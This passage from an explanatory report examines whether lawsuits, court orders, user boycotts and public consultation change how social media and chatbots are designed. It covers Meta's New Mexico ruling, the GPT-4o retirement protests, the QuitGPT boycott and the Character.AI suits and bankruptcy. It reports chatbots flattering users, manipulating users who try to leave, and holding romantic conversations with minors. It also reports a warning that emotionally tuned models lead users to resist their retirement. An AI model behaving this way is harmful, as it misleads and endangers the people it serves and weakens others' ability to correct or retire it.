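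The evidence that the platforms had caused a mental health crisis was weaker. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated from a 2023 survey that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey. But unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate that from harm the platforms cause. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid considered this too narrow a reading of the evidence as a whole. The legal test required only that Meta be a contributing cause.

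On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had wanted a 15-year programme. Biedscheid limited it to five years and reduced the sum again because other companies shared the blame. The two awards total $942 million. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court also ruled on the design of Facebook and Instagram, though only for users in New Mexico:

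| Feature | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month across both apps |
| Notifications to under-18s | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, except messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden by default for under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Suggested accounts | Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
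| AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s, and none with adults that involve a minor |
| Information about risks | A banner for minors every week and for adults every month, plus daily screens for new teenage users in their first 30 days |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change ordered |
| Algorithms that choose posts | No change ordered |
| Strict age checks at sign-up | Refused, but Meta must ask suspected under-13s for proof of age |
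| Independent monitor | Refused; Meta must report to the court twice a year |

Meta may therefore still rank posts in the feed as it did before, which is what matters most to critics of engagement. The exception is the rule on suggested accounts, which restricts whom the software can recommend to whom. That rule responds to some of the most disturbing evidence at the trial, including an internal Meta document from June 2019 reporting that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

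### Why the judge left the feed alone

Biedscheid agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use, but gave three reasons for not restricting them.

Biedscheid feared that ordering Meta to change infinite scroll, autoplay and its algorithms would violate both Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, and the First Amendment protects speech. He had ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the state was complaining about design, but these features determine how people see other users' posts. Notifications and like counts are less closely connected to the posts themselves. Torrez considers both Section 230 and the children's privacy law that limited the order on age checks outdated, according to KANW (2026).

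Biedscheid also worried about competition. Only Meta was in court, and YouTube and TikTok each have more daily users among American teenagers than Instagram does. If Meta alone had to give up infinite scroll, many teenagers might leave for its rivals, which would damage Meta without helping them much. This is the problem of the two competing firms again. Biedscheid answered that rules for an entire industry have to come from legislatures and regulators, and noted that Britain, the EU and Australia had all made theirs that way.

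The remaining reason was that Biedscheid found the state's requests on algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified about algorithms, had suggested several other goals for Meta's feed. The company could ask people more often what they value, or measure value over the long run instead of in short experiments. A more precise request might have answered the objection about vagueness, though not the other two, but it would have required methods of measurement that researchers are still developing.

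### How much the order would change

Meta itself had proposed much of what Biedscheid did order. On compulsive use, he wrote that he was largely adopting the company's proposals and requiring it to keep them for five years. He also adopted its proposals on age checks, while calling them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta had considerably improved its protections for teenagers while the case was under way. Companies can easily reverse voluntary changes, so it is useful that the order prevents Meta from withdrawing these protections once the publicity fades.

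The time limit of 90 hours a month is loose, because few teenagers average three hours a day on these two apps. It would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. Because the limit is monthly, someone could use Instagram for nine hours a day for ten days before reaching it. A teenager whose account gives a false age would not be subject to the limit.

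The information screens are also milder than some news reports implied. Biedscheid specified that they are not meant to frighten people or discourage them from using the apps. Meta must explain risks and tools plainly, including how to reset a feed that has narrowed to one subject, and the state must approve the wording.

Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would appeal. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses while any appeal is pending. Most of the new measures have therefore been ordered but not introduced.

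New Mexico won a much larger penalty of $25 billion against Meta in October 2026, but in a separate case about the handling of user data. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that experts thought an appeal court might well reduce the penalty.

### The Los Angeles trials and the settlement with the states

On 25 March 2026, the day after New Mexico's jury trial ended, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay rather than on the content she had watched. YouTube argued, among other things, that it isn't a social media platform.

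The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reported that the jury assigned 70 per cent of the compensation to Meta and 30 per cent to Google, YouTube's owner. The judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

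Meta takes in $6 million in revenue about every 15 minutes. The threat comes from similar lawsuits, thousands of which the verdict could influence, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). A thousand awards of $6 million would cost $6 billion.

The companies avoided a second verdict by settling with two teenagers who blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Their trial was due in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled, and Meta did so during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last defendant, settled during the trial, Reuters reported on 2 November in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements compensate plaintiffs but do not clarify the law on addictive design.

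Meta made its biggest concession in August, twenty days after the New Mexico order, when it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The deal ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta also agreed to a hard daily limit on children's use of Facebook and Instagram, pauses during use, no notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and parental controls, and limits on like counts.

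These measures are close to those in the New Mexico order, but they would reach children across most of the country, and a daily limit prevents the binges that a monthly one allows. The settlement was only a proposal when the states announced it, so it's too early to credit it with changing the product, let alone benefiting children.

Money alone may not change design, even in these amounts. New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $4,800 for every teenager who used Instagram there in March 2024, many times what Meta earns from an American user in a year. But Meta owes that sum for past conduct, whether or not it changes its products now. A penalty affects later design decisions only if the company expects to owe more for choosing an engaging design than a restrained one. The prospect of more trials creates that expectation, and a settlement that ends them removes some of it, so the design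 terms matter more than the $17 billion.

The Los Angeles verdict suggests another way around the obstacle that stopped Biedscheid. A jury can make a company pay damages for the harm autoplay causes, even if no judge orders it to turn autoplay off. If the verdict survives the appeals, enough similar awards could make autoplay unprofitable.

### What carries over to chatbots

Facebook's experience in 2018 applies almost unchanged to chatbots. A developer that replaces thumbs-up ratings with a score for "supportive" or "meaningful" conversations still has to define those qualities numerically, and training will push the model toward whatever that definition rewards. Outsiders who campaign for the new target without asking to see how it is scored may change little beyond the developer's wording.

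Companies will probably also give up peripheral features first. Meta accepted limits on hours, notifications and like counts, and TikTok dropped a rewards scheme, but both kept the systems that select what people see. A chatbot company could similarly add break reminders and parental controls and send fewer notifications without changing its central system, which is the model and the training that shapes it. The distinction between peripheral features and the central system matters more for chatbots because time spent is a poor measure of the harm they do. A three-hour daily limit would not have helped the woman who quarrelled with her sister, since a few minutes of bad advice were enough to do harm.

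Competition would weaken an order against a single chatbot company, just as it would have weakened one against Meta alone.

The law is likely to be harder on chatbots than on social media. Section 230 covers material that someone else provides, whereas the developer's own model writes a chatbot's replies. The New Mexico order shows how much this can matter. Biedscheid would not interfere with how Instagram ranks posts, but he prohibited Meta's chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors and did not discuss Section 230 or the First Amendment in that part of the ruling. He was also unimpressed by Meta's surprise that people misused its chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round its safety tools, so it had reason to expect them to try the same with a chatbot. One trial judge's order doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's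 replies, and this one covers only romance and sex, not flattery or dependence.

Chatbots are also easier to test from outside. Every Instagram user sees a different feed based on years of personal data, so researchers need the company's help or a volunteer's phone to study it. Anyone can send the same thousand messages to two chatbots and compare the replies, as Huang and colleagues did. If a state asked a court to limit how often a chatbot breaks a specified rule, testers could at least measure whether the company complied. Personalisation could make such tests less reliable, because a chatbot that remembers its user may treat a tester's new account differently.

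Advertisers have even less power over most chatbot companies than they had over Facebook. Anthropic has no advertisers, and OpenAI has enough to replace a large one that leaves. Ordinary customers may have more power over chatbot companies than they had over social media companies. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses a way to keep in touch with friends who stay, but someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude loses only some saved conversations and what the chatbot had learned about them.

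## Do users' choices and complaints change products?

A customer who is unhappy with a product can leave or complain. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and argued that loyalty affects which one people choose, since people attached to a product have more reason to stay and complain. Exit and voice should both influence chatbot companies. Users can switch apps in minutes, and in April 2025 their complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update that made its chatbot especially flattering, within days of releasing it.

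Leaving a product puts more pressure on its developer when switching is easy. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) cites researchers who argue that people who can't take their data with them are locked in and have less power to negotiate. By March 2026, Anthropic had made switching to Claude easier with a feature for importing memories. Even so, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app analytics company Apptopia, found that 86 per cent of American users relied on a single chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026. When people tried a second chatbot, they usually ended up spending more time with the first. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5 per cent.

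People also have to notice the harm before they can leave or complain. Users noticed when ChatGPT said a café for soggy cereal had potential, but the woman who quarrelled with her sister didn't know she had anything to complain about. The company must also care about losing the person harmed. The sister was never a customer, and losing a free user usually costs OpenAI much less than losing a subscriber.

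When users leave, a company learns that something is wrong but not what. In October 2025, when OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, Turley thought the problem was that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Customers who leave can therefore push a developer toward the more engaging design. Complaints do come with reasons, but only from people who care enough to write them down.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

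OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default. Within hours, thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers and said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

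In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Others objected mainly to having no choice. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights, though the posts show only that the two occurred together. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what most users thought.

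Users who chose the restored model could still be switched to another one. In late September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could do this in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Altman then promised a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI says it took the same feedback into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

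In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000. Both figures understate the model's appeal, because free users had been unable to choose it since August. Supporters sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman, and some tried to build their own copies of the model.

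Protesters asked for much the same thing in August and February, but succeeded only in August. That month, OpenAI had removed the model without warning from people who had built habits and work around it. By February it had given about two weeks' notice, offered a partial substitute and gathered six months of figures showing how few people still chose the old model. Altman had accepted the complaint in August, but on terms that made the model's future depend on how much people used it.

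OpenAI gave way to complaints twice in 2025, first in April, when users objected to flattery, and again in August, when they wanted a sycophantic model back. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025), suggested that users complained in April because flattering answers probably win when people compare two responses side by side, but become tiresome when every response is like that. If so, complaints can alert the company to flattery that is crude enough to annoy people, but not to flattery they enjoy, which they complain about only when the company takes it away.

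*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. If OpenAI consulted these users, it would be hearing opinions that its own product had shaped. That is a reason to be careful with such complaints, but not to dismiss them. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026, argues that a newer version may not replace what long-term users valued, and that companies should consider this before retiring a model. The campaigners were well placed to report what they had lost but less able to judge whether GPT-4o had been good for them, and the people it had harmed most were unlikely to be posting in its favour.

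Making warmth a setting is a reasonable compromise, since it gives a friendlier chatbot only to people who want one. But training a model to be warm can make it agree with users' mistakes, so developers need to test the warm setting for sycophancy as much as the default.

### Leaving ChatGPT over advertising

During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic made its case against advertising in chatbots with four commercials in which a chatbot steers people from a sincere question to a sponsored product. In one, a man asks how to talk to his mother and the chatbot sends him to a dating site. Claude then climbed from 41st to 7th place in Apple's American App Store and its downloads rose by 32 per cent, according to Quartz.

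Some of those people may have been rejecting ads in ChatGPT, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time. Claude's rise in the rankings was also brief. Figures in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) imply that it was outside the top 20 again by 22 February. OpenAI kept its ads and went on extending them to more countries. A restrained design can attract customers, but too few people left ChatGPT to make OpenAI adopt one.

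### The QuitGPT boycott

A much larger rush to Claude began at the end of February, for a different reason. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon, which wanted looser limits on military use of the company's models. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon hours after those talks broke down. A campaign called QuitGPT, which had started over a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

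On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent in a day and one-star reviews by 775 per cent, according to Lee of the analytics company Sensor Tower. Claude reached first place in the App Store, and on 2 March its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2 per cent on the previous week. Uninstalls had previously been low, so even a large percentage rise meant losing few users.

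QuitGPT soon counted 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that this included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the news. A rally on 3 March drew 40 to 50 people, according to Open's *‘QuitGPT’*. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by a whistleblower-support organisation, the organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters and an estimated 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. The publisher had not verified these figures. If all 200,000 subscribers had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $48 million, less than 0.5 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

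OpenAI had already lost more to ordinary competition than to the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, before the boycott took off. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok gained share over the same period.

The boycott faded slowly. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*. Some of that increase could reflect growth in users. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the campaign was still recruiting young people in June. Its organisers have since also begun asking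 politicians to refuse money from a fund that Brockman helped to set up.

By 3 March, three days after announcing its Pentagon contract, OpenAI was renegotiating it to add an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The boycott's organisers say that pressure from employees also mattered, so the boycott alone doesn't explain the change.

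But QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop funding Donald Trump and technology companies' political committees, and the company to refuse work on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These demands had nothing to do with product design, and meeting them would not have made ChatGPT less flattering or easier to stop using. The episode shows that bad publicity and a visible rival can help move OpenAI quickly on a contract. A boycott over design would be harder to organise, because many users enjoy being flattered, whereas a donation is a single public fact that angers people as soon as they hear about it.

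### Products that people use and wish did not exist

People may also keep using a product because they would be worse off if they left while others stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. A student who dislikes Instagram may keep using it because all her friends are there. Economists usually measure a product's value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. That method assumes everyone else keeps using the product, so it counts the fear of being left out as a benefit.

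The researchers tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. They then asked how much each would need if the other participating students at their university were being paid to deactivate too. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have everyone in the study deactivate together. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could carry out their choices with real money.

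| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participants were quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows are consistent because someone who quits alone is left out. If we value nobody having TikTok at zero, the average user's position with the app is worth −$24. Quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off, at −$79. It therefore makes sense for each person to use TikTok, even though the average user would prefer that nobody had it.

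Students put a large positive value on maps apps in the same kind of experiment, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the result. The percentages are less certain. Only 57 per cent of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students signed up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent on average, though those who thought it more likely were even more willing to pay.

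Chatbots probably resemble maps apps more than Instagram in this respect. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, and people without Replika aren't excluded from their friends' social lives. The trap is more plausible at work and in education, where a student may use ChatGPT only because classmates do and their essays set the standard. Even then the pressure is to use some chatbot, and a tactful one would work as well as a flattering one. People more often stay with a particular chatbot because of habit, saved memories or attachment, none of which depends on what other people do. This makes exit somewhat easier, since each user who leaves benefits without having to persuade anyone else. That could change if companies build chatbots into group chats and social networks, where leaving would mean being left out.

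### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Companies can also invite people to comment before anything goes wrong. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, since OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's judgments.

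Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some changes, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording of one. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new one allows political content written for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

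These were changes to a text, and OpenAI did not report whether ChatGPT behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI also chose the prompts and did not show participants the final proposals. Ranking single responses or giving them a thumbs-up is badly suited to questions about engagement, because people can't see what a month of such responses would do. OpenAI concedes that participants judged erotica without considering emotional reliance.

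Anthropic went further in 2023, in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution, the list of principles it uses in training. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The company then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language and maths. The public's rules did change how a model behaved, but it was a research model that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

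In both exercises, the company decided what to do with the answers. Participants could not stop a release or require the company to explain a refusal, so they had less power than the angry subscribers of August 2025.

### What people say they want and what they use

Participants in OpenAI's exercise tended to agree with its rules on honesty, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, but people in the quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to an AI that flattered them. Both results can be true, because people who mistake flattery for objectivity can sincerely want an impartial adviser and still choose one that flatters them.

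People's choice of app also reveals little about the personality they prefer in a chatbot, because they may choose it for other reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for adopting it than the quality of its answers. Claude users put its suitability for work tasks first, though the survey included only 45 of them.

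People can use a product and still want it restricted or gone. Drivers can support a speed limit without giving up their cars, and most of the TikTok users in the trap experiment would have paid to get rid of the app. Even so, technology executives sometimes treat what people use as a more honest sign of their views than what they say. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company called Verb, saying of people who call themselves anti-AI that "they're using it".

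## Do lawsuits change how chatbots are designed?

A single injured person can sue a developer, whereas a boycott works only if many people join. If that person wins, the developer has to pay for a harm that a family would otherwise have borne and that would never have appeared in the company's accounts. Liability could therefore give a developer a reason to fix a design even when most of its customers like it.

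American courts mostly judge a design by asking whether a safer one would have been worth its cost. In negligence law, the classic version comes from Judge Learned Hand, who had to decide in 1947 whether a barge's owner should have kept an attendant on board. Hand reasoned that people owe a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

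B < PL

To prove a design defect under product liability law, the injured person must show in many states that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California and some other states also accept proof that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm, which matters for chatbots because so much of their behaviour comes from training.

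Alternative designs are easy to find among chatbots. Flourish, for example, was the only companion app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit that let users say goodbye without manipulating them.

### A precaution that the law requires and a company skips

Suppose the company behind a companion app could train its chatbot to drop its character and bring in a human counsellor whenever a teenager talks about suicide. In this invented example, the precaution would cost $3 million a year and cut the expected number of deaths and serious injuries from 0.8 a year to 0.3. A jury would value each at $10 million, so the precaution would prevent $5 million in expected harm a year. Its $3 million cost (B) is less than that $5 million (PL), so the company owes the precaution to its users.

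A company that had to pay in full for every injury would spend the $3 million to save $5 million. But several things reduce its expected savings. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Damages avoided per year of precaution |
|---|---|
| The company pays in full for every injury | $5.0 million |
| Only half of the families sue and prove causation | $2.5 million |
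| They settle for 80 per cent of what a jury would award | $2.0 million |
| Payment comes four years later, discounted at 10 per cent a year | $1.4 million |
| There is one chance in four that the company is insolvent by then | $1.0 million |

The company now saves $2 million by doing nothing. Awards would have to be about three times as large for the precaution to pay for itself, and larger awards also make insolvency more likely. Legal fees, bad publicity and punitive damages give the company more reason to take the precaution. Insurance weakens that incentive unless insurers charge more for a dangerous design.

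Causation is probably the hardest of these obstacles. A teenager who dies by suicide may have been depressed before ever opening the app, and American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can keep a company from being held liable.

The company and the court may also disagree about B. If a companion app loses $3 million because its chatbot stops pleading with people to stay, the company counts that as a cost. Its users have lost very little, since most of them were trying to leave. On the other hand, a company pays damages for the people its chatbot harms and isn't compensated for the ones it comforts. Heavy liability could therefore produce a chatbot that gives a helpline number at the first mention of sadness and says nothing else.

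Liability also works only for harms big enough to sue over. Neither the woman who quarrelled with her sister nor the sister has a case that a lawyer would take. If a million people each suffer a little from flattery, the total harm may be large, but the developer will probably never pay damages for it.

### The first suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that his breakdown was closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed suit in a federal court in Florida against the company, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders.

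Character.AI announced changes the same day, including a notice after an hour of continuous use, a pop-up directing people to a suicide prevention line, and a version of the model less likely to give minors sensitive material. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and said parental controls would follow. Teenagers could still talk to its characters for as long as they liked.

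Character.AI asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss Garcia's case, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Conway refused to dismiss most of it. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In her view, the company hadn't adequately explained why words that a language model strings together should count.

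Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because the strictest liability applies only to products. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. It contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as a tool, like a compass. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

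That line creates a problem for lawsuits over flattery. Age checks, time limits and notifications are clearly design. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes from training, which seems like a design choice, but the user sees it as an opinion in a reply. To treat it as design, a court would have to consider the training that made such replies likely, not just the reply itself.

Character.AI did not rely on Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what other people post, when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. A company in its position might use that defence because users write the descriptions of many characters, though the company's own model writes the replies. Courts had already allowed some design claims despite Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap after a fatal car crash because their complaint was about a filter that displayed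 a user's speed, not about anyone's message.

### The ban on open-ended chat and the settlements

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, first by limiting their time and then by removing their access. This is a more drastic change than any court ordered for social media, because the company took its central feature away from a whole group of users. The company mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on it.

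Banning teenagers makes sense for a company that fears liability. If it makes its chatbot safer for them instead, some will still come to harm and their families can still sue. A ban removes most of that risk, except from teenagers who get past the age check. Teenagers who enjoyed or benefited from the app lose it, and they have no claim against the company for withdrawing it.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' cases. The companies admitted no liability in the court filings and did not disclose the terms. The settlements spared the families years of litigation, but they left Conway's ruling as one trial judge's preliminary view, and no jury decided whether the design was defective. The secret terms also make liability less useful as a guide for rivals, who can't estimate the L in Hand's formula without knowing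 what Character.AI paid.

The families could not settle on behalf of the states. Kentucky had its own suit against the company, and the *Complaint* from its Attorney General's Office names both founders as defendants. Suing people as well as companies is one way to deal with insolvency, because a founder may still have money after the company runs out.

Character.AI's terms of service could also limit what it owed. They cap damages at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *$100 Liability Cap*. A court may well refuse to enforce the cap against the family of a dead child, but the family would have to fight it in court.

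### What bankrupted Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The court filings allow a comparison of these pressures. The figures below come from a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The 2026 monthly averages are eight-month totals divided by eight.

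| Character.AI | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 (average) | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 (average) | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, August 2026 (the peak) | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Computing alone cost Character.ai more than it earned in its best month. With salaries included, it would have lost about $4 million a month even without legal fees, settlements or any other costs. Its insurers also reimbursed it for some settlements, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company conceded its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

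But a company can lose money for years if investors keep funding it, as OpenAI's do. Character.AI's investors stopped, and Rijo reports, citing the declaration, that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. The company still had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, enough for roughly seven months at the rate it was losing money. Most likely, computing costs made it dependent on new investment and the legal threat helped cut that off. If so, the cases investors feared put more pressure on Character.AI than the cases it had paid for.

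According to the filings, the company also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026 to earn more. By August 2026, advertising brought in $2.5 million a month. Monthly subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million that same month, long after the company had begun to exclude minors. Active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app, though the declaration doesn't date that figure. Character.AI therefore had more financial reason to hold the attention of its remaining users while lawsuits were forcing it to give up its youngest ones.

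### The December sale

On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced that it had found buyers through its bankruptcy auction. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the app, brand and models for more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backs Smirks and Pangs. In early December the bankruptcy court had not yet approved either deal, and a hearing was due on the 7th and 8th.

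Insolvency weakens liability in practice because a bankruptcy sale usually lets the buyer take the assets without the old debts. People with claims over past harm then have to share with other creditors whatever the bankrupt company has left. The app keeps running, and its new owner is responsible for what the chatbots do after the sale, but not necessarily for what they did before it.

In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to impose nine conditions on anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract the company then offered bidders included none of them. Under that contract, state investigations also could not count as a serious setback to the deal. The states later said that the company held the chat histories of more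 than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

They have made some progress on privacy, or at least Character.AI has moved in their direction. It says no under-18 accounts or data will pass to the buyer, which has promised to keep the company's safety and privacy standards. The buyer will need new staff to do so, because 66 of the 86 employees Character.AI had at the end of September had accepted jobs at Disney by the time of the bankruptcy. Only 18 remained on the payroll, six of whom worked on safety.

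### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o's memory, human manner and flattery to make people dependent on it, and had rushed it to market. They sought damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm.

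OpenAI responded in public on the same day. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and said it was working on parental controls. The changes then came in this order:

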